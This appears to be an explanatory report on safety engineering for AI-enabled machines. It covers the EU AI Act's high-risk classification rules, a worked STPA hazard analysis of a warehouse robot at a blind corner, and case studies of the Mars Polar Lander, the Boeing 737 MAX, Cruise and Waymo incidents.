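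Under the European Commission's draft, several AI systems count as a single system if they form part of a larger one and their joint purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. For example, a recruitment tool might use one module to extract facts from applications, another to score them and a third to write the shortlist. The first module's developer might claim the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but the exemption would not apply if the combined tool influences who gets an interview. The rule also covers AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Parts that are genuinely separable and do only procedural or preparatory work can stay outside the rule.

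Lawyers have read this rule mainly as a way to prevent evasion. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes that companies cannot use modular design or AI agents to avoid the high-risk category. Out-Law, a legal news service, quotes a lawyer who welcomes the rule because companies could otherwise split a system artificially to avoid that category.

In a September 2026 article criticising the draft guidelines, the software industry association BSA objects that the developer of a low-risk module could become responsible for a high-risk system because of what a customer built with it. BSA points out that Article 25 of the Act already makes a company responsible if it makes a system high-risk by changing the system's purpose.

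BSA is right that a supplier cannot control every later use of its module. That calls for clearer duties, but the case for assessing the combination is just as strong. The Omnibus helps clarify who must do what. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing what information and technical access the suppliers will give, with an exception for most free and open-source components. A developer whose product someone else turns into a high-risk system must pass on its known limitations and failure modes, unless it has clearly ruled out such a use. Sharing this kind of information would have helped the suppliers of the robot's detector and brake in the earlier example, who never saw each other's numbers.

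The combination rule, however, is of limited use for catching interaction hazards. It appears only in the chapter on Annex III and concerns decisions about individuals, so it would not combine a robot's detector with its planner. It combines AI systems with each other but not with brakes, shelving or staff. It also depends on an intended purpose, whereas dangerous interactions are typically unplanned. If a stock-ordering agent and a robot-scheduling agent from different companies began to react to each other and crowded an aisle with robots, the rule would not apply because the agents would have no joint high-risk purpose.

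### Duties that begin after classification

Once a system is high-risk, the Act covers a much wider range of hazards. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use, and must also consider foreseeable misuse. These risks don't have to involve a malfunction, so Article 9 covers a planner that takes a blind corner too fast in normal use, provided that the situation was reasonably foreseeable.

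Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the design of the AI system or through technical information. That includes the risk at the corner, because the planner could slow down. Article 72, on monitoring systems after sale, requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems.

The Act therefore applies its narrower test first. A provider has to consider unsafe behaviour in normal use only after its system has qualified as a safety component, and whether a component without a protective purpose qualifies depends on what would happen if it malfunctioned. This order could be decisive for the planner behind a speed limiter, because a provider that concludes the planner is not a safety component never has to do the analysis of normal use that might have shown that conclusion to be unwise.

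The AI Act's requirements on matters like training data, record-keeping and human oversight would not apply to the planner. Product law would still cover it, because a manufacturer must assess the risks of the whole machine.

Article 9 also doesn't apply directly to every product covered by Annex I. Products in Section A of the annex come under the full set of high-risk requirements. For products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and the EU is to write corresponding requirements into each sector's laws. Lane assistance can therefore be a high-risk safety component without Article 9 binding its provider. Of the four systems in the table, the combustion optimiser is the clearest example of one that Article 9 would cover directly.

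### Machinery moves to its own rules

The Omnibus also moves machinery, including the warehouse robot, from Section A to Section B. The European Parliament and Council explain that applying the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation together might lead to overlaps, and that they wanted to simplify the rules for machines that use AI without lowering the level of protection. The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for products take effect.

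Trade unions objected to the move. One reason for concern is that the text replaces existing requirements with ones the Commission still has to write. If the Commission is late, factories and warehouses could have high-risk AI in their machines with no AI-specific duties in force. Legislators set the deadline to avoid this gap, but the EU has already postponed the high-risk rules once because supporting work was late.

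The move could improve how interaction hazards are handled. Machinery law covers the machine as a whole, including the people around it. If the new AI requirements appear alongside the general duty to assess the machine's risks, the same engineers may well consider the planner, the brake and the view at the corner together. Under two separate laws, different teams could easily have written the AI file and the machine file.

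The new requirements will still cover only AI that counts as high-risk under Article 6(1). The robot would have to be on the Machinery Regulation's list of machines that need closer scrutiny, and the planner would have to meet the same test as before. A manufacturer who fits the 2.0 m/s limiter could therefore make the same argument for leaving the planner out.

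## How does control-theoretic hazard analysis work?

Under both the engineering standards and the AI Act, the danger at the robot's blind corner is found only if somebody thinks of it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding such dangers. In four steps, the analyst works from the outcomes a company wants to avoid down to the commands that parts of the system give one another, without having to assume that anything has broken.

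### Safety as a control problem

Almost all the older hazard analysis methods assume that accidents happen through a chain of failures, each leading directly to the next, according to Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013). For example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, the weakened wall bursts under pressure, and fragments hit someone. Engineers can break the chain at any link, such as by using a metal that doesn't corrode or putting a barrier around the tank. Leveson (2004) accepts that this model works well when physical parts fail. But the model is little help to an engineer at the blind corner, where no event in the chain is a failure.

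STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, replaces the chain with a control loop. A controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback about the results, and has to keep the process within constraints. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint that safety depends on. Leveson and Thomas use air traffic as an example. If each airline chose its own times and routes, they might all try to land at Chicago at 5 pm, and the aircraft could collide even if none had a fault. Air traffic control keeps them apart, but makes some flights later than their airlines would like. The warehouse robot's planner resembles an airline choosing its own schedule, and the warehouse has no equivalent of air traffic control.

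Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, describes the approach as a shift from making components more reliable to enforcing constraints on the system's behaviour. This changes how engineers write requirements. Leveson and Thomas quote a civil aviation reliability target that requires total loss of wheel braking, on landing or in an abandoned take-off, to occur fewer than five times in ten million flights. A constraint for the same aircraft is that it must slow down at a given rate within a given time of landing. Brakes that almost never fail would meet the target, but the aircraft violates the constraint whenever it doesn't slow down as required, even if the cause is a wet runway or a computer with incorrect data.

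Leveson and Thomas argue that such targets made sense when brakes consisted of hardware with known failure rates, but that nobody can show that a system full of software meets them. The constraints they propose instead don't include an estimate of how often the system will violate them, so a company can't use them to decide how much money to spend on enforcement. The analyst can rank the results by the severity of the losses they might lead to, but this ranking doesn't account for likelihood.

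### Controllers from software to regulators

STAMP uses "control" broadly to include interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance and the law. Controllers form layers, with regulators near the top, then company managers, then supervisors and operators, then software, and the physical machine at the bottom. Each layer directs the one below through rules, budgets, targets or speed commands. Feedback travels upwards as accident reports, delivery figures and sensor readings. An analyst can therefore treat a manager's delivery target and a computer's speed command in the same way, as commands that could be dangerous in some circumstances. Commands in the model may also be disobeyed. For example, a pilot may disregard an air traffic controller's instruction if that is necessary to keep the aircraft safe.

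Every controller acts on a process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls. For a person this is a mental picture, and for software it is a set of stored values. A controller can follow its rules correctly and still cause an accident if its process model is wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe how this could happen with an aircraft's automatic brakes. While the anti-skid function is working, a wheel may stop turning for a moment. The sensor accurately reports zero wheel speed, and the software's process model then wrongly shows the aircraft as stopped, so the software doesn't apply the brakes although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

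Process models also go out of date. After an unannounced increase in the planner's top speed, like the one described earlier, the detector and brake teams keep making decisions based on the old speed. Process models also become outdated more gradually, as brakes wear and managers rearrange shelves. Leveson and Thomas therefore want a hazard analysis before every planned change. For unplanned changes, they recommend leading indicators, which are signs that an assumption made during design no longer holds. In the warehouse, a rising number of emergency stops near one corner would be a good indicator.

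### Losses, hazards and constraints

STPA begins with the people who have a stake in the system, who list the losses they will not accept. These can include damage to a company's reputation or a failed mission as well as injuries. For the warehouse, a short list might be:

- L-1: a person is injured or killed.
- L-2: goods or equipment are damaged.
- L-3: deliveries fall behind schedule.

The third loss belongs on the list because a robot that never moved would avoid the other two.

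Next, the analyst lists the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten, describing each as a state of the whole system, and avoiding the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem. An obvious first hazard is "the robot comes too close to a person". To make a broad hazard more specific, Leveson and Thomas ask what someone would have to control to prevent it. For the robot, that includes its speed, its direction and when it sets off.

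Whether the robot is moving too fast depends on how much distance it has to stop. It has to be able to stop before it reaches anyone it might meet, including someone at the edge of what it can see. This leads back to the hazard from the original example.

The analyst then turns each hazard around to get a constraint:

- H-1: the robot is moving too fast to stop within its clear view [L-1, L-2].
- SC-1: the robot must always be able to stop within its clear view [H-1].

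A later reader can use the references in brackets to trace each requirement back to the loss it prevents. SC-1 was missing from every team's specification. The analyst has written it without mentioning a planner, a detector or a brake, and it leaves the solution open. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming a device at this stage, because a team that has already decided on a better detector may never consider moving the shelves.

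### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands point down and feedback points up. For the warehouse it might contain these controllers, from top to bottom:

| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulator | Rules and inspections for the manufacturer and the warehouse | Accident reports, inspection results |
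| Robot manufacturer | Speed limit and software updates for the robot | Fault logs, customer complaints |
| Warehouse manager | Shelf layout, delivery targets | Deliveries per hour, injury reports |
| Route planner | Route and speed for the drive motor | Robot's position and current speed |
| Person detector | Stop command for the brake | Camera images |

The planner sets the speed but has no information about how far the robot can see. That distance depends on where the warehouse manager places the shelves, but neither the planner nor the manufacturer who set the speed limit receives information about the layout. Leveson and Thomas note that drawing the diagram sometimes makes flaws "painfully obvious", such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe command.

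A control structure shows functions, though, and according to Leveson and Thomas, it does not usually capture geometric relationships such as how close two components are. The corner therefore does not appear in the diagram. The analyst has to add it in the next step, as one of the circumstances in which a command could be dangerous.

An analyst can start with one controller, one command and one process, and add detail as the design develops. The analyst can therefore run STPA before anyone has chosen a sensor or written any code, when moving a safety duty from one component to another takes little work.

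### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, analysts look for contexts in which each command in the control structure would lead to a hazard. A command can lead to a hazard in four ways, which the table illustrates with the planner's speed command.

| How the command is unsafe | Example for the planner's speed command |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The planner doesn't command a lower speed as the robot approaches a corner with a short view [H-1] |
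| Given when it leads to a hazard | The planner commands 2.0 m/s where the robot has only 2.0 m of clear view [H-1] |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The planner commands a lower speed only after the robot has reached the corner [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The planner ends the lower speed before the robot has passed the side aisle [H-1] |

Each entry needs a context, because designers would never include a command that was dangerous in every situation. The context has to be the actual state of the world. "The planner commands 2.0 m/s when it wrongly calculates that the view is clear" would be a mistake, because it includes one possible cause of the dangerous command and so hides the others.

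These questions resemble the older worksheets that consider each function as lost, late or wrong. The important difference is in the row for commands the planner gives. On an older worksheet, a speed is wrong if it departs from what the designers intended, so 2.0 m/s is acceptable. In STPA, the analyst compares the command with the hazards from the first step, and 2.0 m/s at the corner leads directly to H-1. This comparison doesn't use the planner's specification, so the analyst can identify the command as dangerous without assuming that anything failed.

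Leveson and Thomas also say the analyst must not leave out an entry just because a safeguard exists. In STPA, the analyst considers the worst case, in which the safeguard may be absent, too slow or unsuited to the situation. The analyst must therefore still examine the planner even if the detector and brake are expected to protect people, and even after someone fits a limiter that caps speed at 2.0 m/s. The limiter would get its own entry, since it lets the robot take the corner at that speed.

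Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", which is plausible as a claim about commands. A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be harmful in itself, come at the wrong time, or last too long or too short a time. But the categories don't ensure that an analyst considers every hazardous context. An analyst could fill in all four rows with examples about icy loading bays and never consider corners.

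### The missing constraint

The analyst now turns each unsafe control action into a rule against it, as with the hazards. The entry for 2.0 m/s at the corner becomes a rule that the planner must command only speeds from which the robot can stop within the distance it can see is clear.

To put this into numbers, the stopping distance from the original example, *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, must be no greater than the length of the clear view, *d*. Solving for the speed *v* gives:

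*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

With the robot's reaction time *t* of 0.5 s and braking rate *a* of 1.5 m/s², the highest safe speed at the corner is 1.81 m/s. It falls to 1.14 m/s where the robot can see only 1.0 m ahead and rises to 2.34 m/s with 3.0 m of clear view, so the existing limit of 2.0 m/s is enough there. A fixed cap of 1.8 m/s would therefore solve the problem at this corner but not at a tighter one, and it would slow the robot needlessly in open aisles.

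The planner can follow this rule only if it has the right information. Leveson and Thomas identify this information by listing a controller's responsibilities, then the information it needs to fulfil them, then the feedback that would supply that information. The planner needs to have the robot's range of clear view at each point on its route, the current performance of the brake, and the robot's reaction time. It could get the first from a map of sight lines or from a sensor that measures the open space ahead, and the second from regular brake tests. The present design includes none of these, so the rule for the planner creates new requirements for several other components. It also requires the warehouse manager to report any change to the shelves.

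The team could instead give the duty to a separate speed limiter or to the manager who places the shelves. STPA shows that someone or something has to enforce the constraint, but the choice depends on cost, speed and how easy each option is to check.

### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe command might occur or why a safe one might not have the intended effect. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts these scenarios by which part of the control loop goes wrong: the controller, the information it receives, the path its command takes, or the process that receives the command. For each part, the analyst has to look for causes that involve a failure and causes that do not.

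For the robot as first designed, the simplest scenario is that the planner's rules do not include clear view. The planner works out the fastest route within its speed limit and commands 2.0 m/s. Leveson and Thomas count this as a flaw in the specified control algorithm, even though the software carries out that algorithm correctly.

If the engineers fix that flaw and give the planner the formula and a map, a wrong process model could still cause the same collision. If the staff move a shelf and nobody updates the map, the planner will calculate with 3.0 m of clear view when the robot has only 2.0 m. If the brake has worn down to 0.8 m/s² and the planner still uses 1.5 m/s², it will allow 1.8 m/s at the corner, but the robot will need 2.9 m to stop from that speed.

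Missing or late feedback is harder to find when every sensor works. In Thomas's method, the analyst reasons backwards from the misleading information that the controller received. The analyst assumes that the sensor worked correctly, works out what it must have been measuring, and then asks people who know the system how the sensor could have measured that while the dangerous situation existed.

For the robot, the misleading information is that nobody is ahead, although a person is about 2 m away and about to cross its path. If the detector works, there was no person in the camera image. The analyst then asks how someone so close could be missing from the image, and anyone who works in that warehouse could answer that the shelves hide the side aisle. The analyst can find this cause without knowing about the corner beforehand, by asking the right people. Thomas reports that on one real project,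 the experts took less than 15 minutes to suggest causes of this kind.

Conflicting controllers produce another group of scenarios. The planner and the detector both affect how the robot moves. For example, a person might step out, see the robot and step back behind the shelves. The detector stops the robot and then correctly reports that the view is clear. The planner's command of 2.0 m/s takes effect again, and the robot speeds up just as the person tries again to cross. To prevent this, the engineers would need a rule for how long a stop command stays in force after the person disappears.

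Finally, the robot may not carry out a command properly. The detector may order a stop in time, but the robot can take longer to stop than the formula predicts because the floor is dusty or the load is unusually heavy. The worn brake from the original example also belongs in this category, so the analysis covers ordinary failures too.

Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing this step to a list of causes such as "worn brake" and "heavy load". An analyst who considers each cause alone can easily miss a combination. The robot might usually cope with either a slightly worn brake or a heavy load alone, but not with both at a corner.

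### What the analysis depends on

STPA can examine only the commands that appear in the control structure. If an analyst decides that the planner is irrelevant to safety and draws only the detector and the brake, there is no speed command to examine. The analyst might still find the problem, because a stop command that takes effect 0.5 s after a person comes into view is too late for a robot moving at 2.0 m/s. But the analyst would probably ask for a faster detector, and might not notice that the robot could slow down instead.

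Noticing the corner also depends on the analyst, because the diagram doesn't show it. The wording of H-1 helps, since an analyst who reads "clear view" may ask where the view is short. If H-1 were only "the robot comes too close to a person", the analyst would need to find the corner later, through the contexts in the third step or the questions in the fourth. With either wording, the analysis needs somebody who knows the building.

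Leveson and Thomas describe a real case similar to the warehouse example. In a 2017 master's thesis, Nathaniel Peper applied STPA to an aircraft factory that was introducing robots and automated vehicles to move large parts. A student trained in STPA guided a team of eight from integration, engineering, operations and maintenance, and they spent about 300 hours on the analysis over three weeks. In one of their scenarios, an object enters a vehicle's field of view and the vehicle hits the object before the vehicle can react. The blind corner is a specific case of this scenario.

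Peper's team also realised that workers could switch off the vehicle's safety scanners to keep up with the production schedule, and that the next operator couldn't tell. The team already knew that workers elsewhere in the company had bypassed scanners. It proposed warning lights or a sound whenever the scanners were off, and a way for the motors to detect that the vehicle was pushing against something. This suggests that a mixed team can find such hazards in a reasonable time, although the account doesn't show how many others the team missed.

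Even when the analysis includes the corner, the speed constraint depends on assumptions about the person. The limit of 1.81 m/s holds if the person stays where they stepped out. If they walk towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, the robot can go no faster than about 0.9 m/s if it is to stop before they meet. Analysts using STPA are meant to consider the worst case, but someone still has to decide what walking speed to assume and whether the person might be looking at a phone.

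The quality of the work also varies. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) sets out the activities and documents that a proper STPA requires, so that companies and governments can demand one in a contract. Vernacchia (2025), who led the group that wrote the standard, says in the presentation *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that people from more than 47 companies developed it over five years.

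In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) used this standard to audit a government-funded project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years, with disappointing results. Of 70 items, the team had fully addressed none, partly addressed 10 and left 57 unaddressed. The engineers were talented and used the right vocabulary, but they had no formal training in the method, no experienced facilitator and no plan for reviewing the work. They had also started before the standard existed, which makes the score look worse than it is.

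Thomas helped develop STPA and so has an interest in blaming poor results on how people use it. But the audit identifies a realistic danger. A team could fill in the table for the robot's speed command by writing "when the speed is too high for the conditions" in every row, without ever looking at the corner.

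## What do accidents show about parts that worked as designed?

Real accidents are rarely as clear-cut as the warehouse collision. Investigators or operators have documented four cases well enough to check what each part did: a lost Mars lander, two crashes of the same type of airliner, a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, and a fleet of robotaxis that blocked streets during a power cut. In most of these cases something failed, but it was often not the part that did the damage.

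### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 during its descent to Mars. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown so that the engines would shut down. The legs unfolded high above the ground, and this movement could cause a brief false signal from a sensor. The software probably stored that signal and acted on it as soon as it began checking for touchdown. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, investigators believed that the engines stopped about 130 feet (40 m) up and that the lander hit the ground at about 50 mph (80 km/h).

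Nobody can confirm that an early shutdown was the cause. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes the review board's evidence for it as compelling, but the board had no flight data to support it and could not rule out other causes, such as a loss of control or a bad landing site.

Leveson uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in *Engineering a Safer World* as an example of an accident without a component failure. False signals were normal for the lander's legs, and under the software's requirements, a signal meant touchdown. The official findings in the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) are less clear-cut. Engineers knew about the false signals and required the software to ignore them, but the written requirement did not describe them and the programmers did not allow for them. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code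 doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) lists missing code and inadequate software testing among the causes. The software seems to have met the requirement as written but not as intended, so whether it failed depends on which of these one treats as the specification.

A stricter safety level would have called for more testing, though it would not have added the missing sentence to the requirement. A test that unfolded the real legs while the flight software was running would probably have exposed the stored signal, even if nobody on the test team was looking for it.

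### Boeing 737 MAX

For the Boeing 737 MAX, investigators also know how the manufacturer classified the function involved. The aircraft's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the wings met the oncoming air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was conventional software, not AI, and followed a fixed rule. If a sensor showed a steep angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

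On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Maintenance staff had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and the replacement read about 21° too high, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The pilots raised it again with the trim switches on their control wheels, which move the same tail surface as MCAS. Using the switches also reset MCAS, so it pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

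The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) counts more than 20 of these inputs over about six minutes. The pilots did not fully cancel the last few, so their remaining effects added up. Each MCAS activation could move the tail by 2.5° out of a possible 4.2°, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, after another false reading set off MCAS.

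Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. Its functional hazard assessment rated this as "major" in normal flight, the second-lowest of four ratings, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". At that rating, Boeing didn't have to trace how combinations of failures could cause the hazard, study the effects of each possible failure, or give MCAS a second sensor.

The rating relied on assumptions about the pilots, which Boeing based on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The two Lion Air crews who flew with the faulty sensor behaved differently:

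| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement of the tail | The crew of the previous flight needed 3 minutes 40 seconds to understand the problem. The crew of the accident flight never identified it. |
| Pilots would respond within 3 seconds and promptly trim away the extra force on the controls | On the accident flight, the captain pulled back in under 2 seconds, but used the trim switches only after MCAS had run for 10 seconds. |
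| Repeated activations would be no worse than one, because pilots would cancel each of them | The first officer's corrections were too small, and the error grew. |
| Pilots could keep control by pulling on the column | The force needed rose above 100 pounds (45 kg). The regulations allow 75 pounds (34 kg). |

The previous crew did land safely after switching off the electric trim, so the assumptions had some basis. But they were too optimistic for something that an aircraft's safety depended on.

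When Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, it moved the simulated tail directly and did not simulate the bad sensor reading that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. According to the NTSB, Boeing never assessed how these alerts would affect the pilots when combined. Each alert worked as designed, but together they hid the problem the pilots most needed to deal with.

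Investigators differ on how well Boeing tested a late change to the design. MCAS could originally move the tail by up to 0.6°, and Boeing raised this limit to 2.5° for low speeds after flight tests. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after this change and that the hazard rating stayed the same. The KNKT found that the simulations had never included an unintended movement of the full 2.5°.

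Some parts did fail in these crashes. A false sensor reading started both. The certified design also included a message to tell pilots that the two sensors disagreed, but a software fault kept it from working on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air hadn't bought. MCAS itself met its specification. The faulty sensor led to a crash through the interaction between MCAS, which started again after each correction, and pilots who corrected it a little at a time.

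KNKT argues that a more severe rating would have prevented much of this. A "hazardous" rating would have required Boeing to study each possible failure, which should have drawn attention to the single sensor. It would also have lowered the acceptable failure rate from 1 in 100,000 hours, the limit for "major", to 1 in 10 million. KNKT estimates the sensor's failure rate at about 1 in a million hours, which meets the "major" limit but is ten times too high for "hazardous".

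But that estimate rests on a single failure in a small fleet. KNKT also counts 25 activations of the stall warning, mostly because of faulty sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on all 737s, or about 1 per 10 million hours. At that rate, Boeing might have been able to justify a single sensor even under a "hazardous" rating. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a single sensor, because certification practice doesn't accept a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe.

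But to choose either of these ratings, Boeing would first have had to realise that pilots might not respond as it assumed, because a rating could only be as accurate as the analysis of how MCAS and the pilots would interact.

Regulators kept the classification process and improved it. The FAA (2022) review of the aircraft treated the single sensor, the repeated commands and the size of the tail movement as separate safety issues. According to FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2022), Boeing had to explain how its assessments of the whole aircraft and of each system fitted together, and how its analysis of individual failures verified them. Boeing also had to produce an integrated safety assessment. This seems sensible, since the danger had come from a function whose effects reached well beyond the system in which Boeing had assessed it.

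### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi slowed slightly, hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped, according to an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, reported in Carrier Management (2024). It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries.

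Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, because a car that stays in its lane after a collision can cause another one. In a recall notice filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said its cars would either pull over or stay where they were, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software wrongly classified a frontal impact as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024) also reports that the software failed to detect where the woman was and was wrong about the car's own position.

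These were perception errors, and Cruise treated the result as a defect. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles, according to a later NHTSA document. So something failed here too, at least if the specification required the car to recognise this kind of collision.

The perception errors would not have led to the dragging if the car had stayed put after any collision that might have involved a person. Pulling over would have been harmless after most collisions. The danger arose because the decision to move depended on perception when perception was likely to be poor. After the impact, most of the woman's body was out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Her position under the car made her hard to detect and made any movement of the car extremely dangerous.

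Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. With the same sensors, the car could have followed a rule against moving when a person has just disappeared from view in front of it.

It is unclear how Cruise had classified the pull-over function, because the two reports it commissioned on the accident both excluded safety engineering from their scope (Koopman, 2024). An analyst using the scoring scheme for cars would probably have given the decision to pull over a high level, since a wrong decision could kill someone. The developers would then have had to test it on more kinds of collision, perhaps including one with a dummy under the front bumper.

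But that work would mainly have made the collision detector right more often. It would not have settled what the car should do when the detector has no good view of the person. An STPA table for the command to pull over could include the context "when someone is under the car" without assuming that any sensor has failed.

Feedback also failed at a higher level, between Cruise and its regulator, which can't correct dangerous behaviour it doesn't know about. According to the company, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the accident.

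### Waymo and the power cut

Two years later, robotaxis from another company, Waymo, caused trouble in San Francisco by staying where they were. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

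This worked for much of the afternoon, according to Waymo (2026), the company's answers to the California Public Utilities Commission. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and the remote workers could not keep up. Cars waited at junctions and worsened the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

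An example with invented numbers shows how a system like this can go from working well to working badly. Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes, even though the workers are answering as fast as ever.

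Real conditions are worse than this, because a waiting car can block others behind it. Waymo employed about 70 remote workers for some 3,000 cars across the United States, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That may well be enough when cars need help at different times, but in a power cut hundreds need it at once.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation, and one bus or tram was held up for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

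The two accounts differ in places. Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but firefighters found one of its cars blocking traffic near the substation at 2.20 pm. Most of the incidents the city recorded came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets. But Waymo says that some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals, and SFMTA accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have confused stops with cars.

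Of the four cases, this one comes closest to an accident in which nothing failed. The substation failed, but it wasn't part of Waymo's system, and the company had designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and the ones that stopped were waiting for confirmation, as intended. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". This is a fair criticism of the company, but it doesn't identify a component that violated its specification. Even the slow hotline didn't violate California's rule that a human operator must answer within 30 seconds, because companies had until 1 July 2026 to comply.

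Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and had not adapted them to the size of its present fleet. Waiting for help is usually the safest choice for one car at a dark junction, and causes only a short delay. But when hundreds of cars wait, they can block the streets that ambulances need.

Conventional classification would probably have missed this. An analyst would ask what happens if a remote worker doesn't answer, and conclude that the car fails safe by staying where it is, so response times have little to do with safety. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo told a city hearing in March that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. Even if that figure is exactly right, it measures how safely the cars drive and doesn't show how a stalled fleet affects an ambulance.

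A better classification could have caught the problem by analysing the whole fleet. Analysts could then have scored the event "many cars stop at once and block emergency vehicles", which is severe and, in a city that expects earthquakes, plausible. They could also have assigned a safety level and a target to each function that prevents it, such as the capacity of the remote team and the ability to clear cars from the road. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake. SFMTA wants emergency planning requirements that increase with fleet size. Both proposals amount to setting safety requirements for the fleet as well as for the car.

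### The problem of hindsight

After each of these accidents, the missing constraint was easy to state. A sceptic could object that this proves little, because anyone looking for it before the accident would have had to pick it out from thousands of other possibilities. One way to test this objection is to look at what the people involved knew beforehand.

| Case | Missing constraint | What people knew beforehand |
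|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | The software must discard touchdown signals from before the final descent | Engineers knew that the legs could give false signals as they unfolded |
| Boeing 737 MAX | One false sensor reading must not push the nose down again and again | Engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation, and false stall warnings had occurred on earlier 737s |
| Cruise | After a collision, the car must not move if a person might be under it | Cruise knew that pulling over was wrong after some collisions, but this sequence of events was very unusual |
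| Waymo | The fleet must not block streets when many cars need help at once | Cars had asked for confirmation in smaller power cuts, and the city had struggled to get help through the hotline in June 2025 |

In three of the four cases, the important facts were available. During the June 2025 incident, dispatchers spent 38 minutes calling Waymo without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message. The objection is strongest for Cruise, where a second car had to throw a pedestrian into the taxi's path before the flaw could matter.

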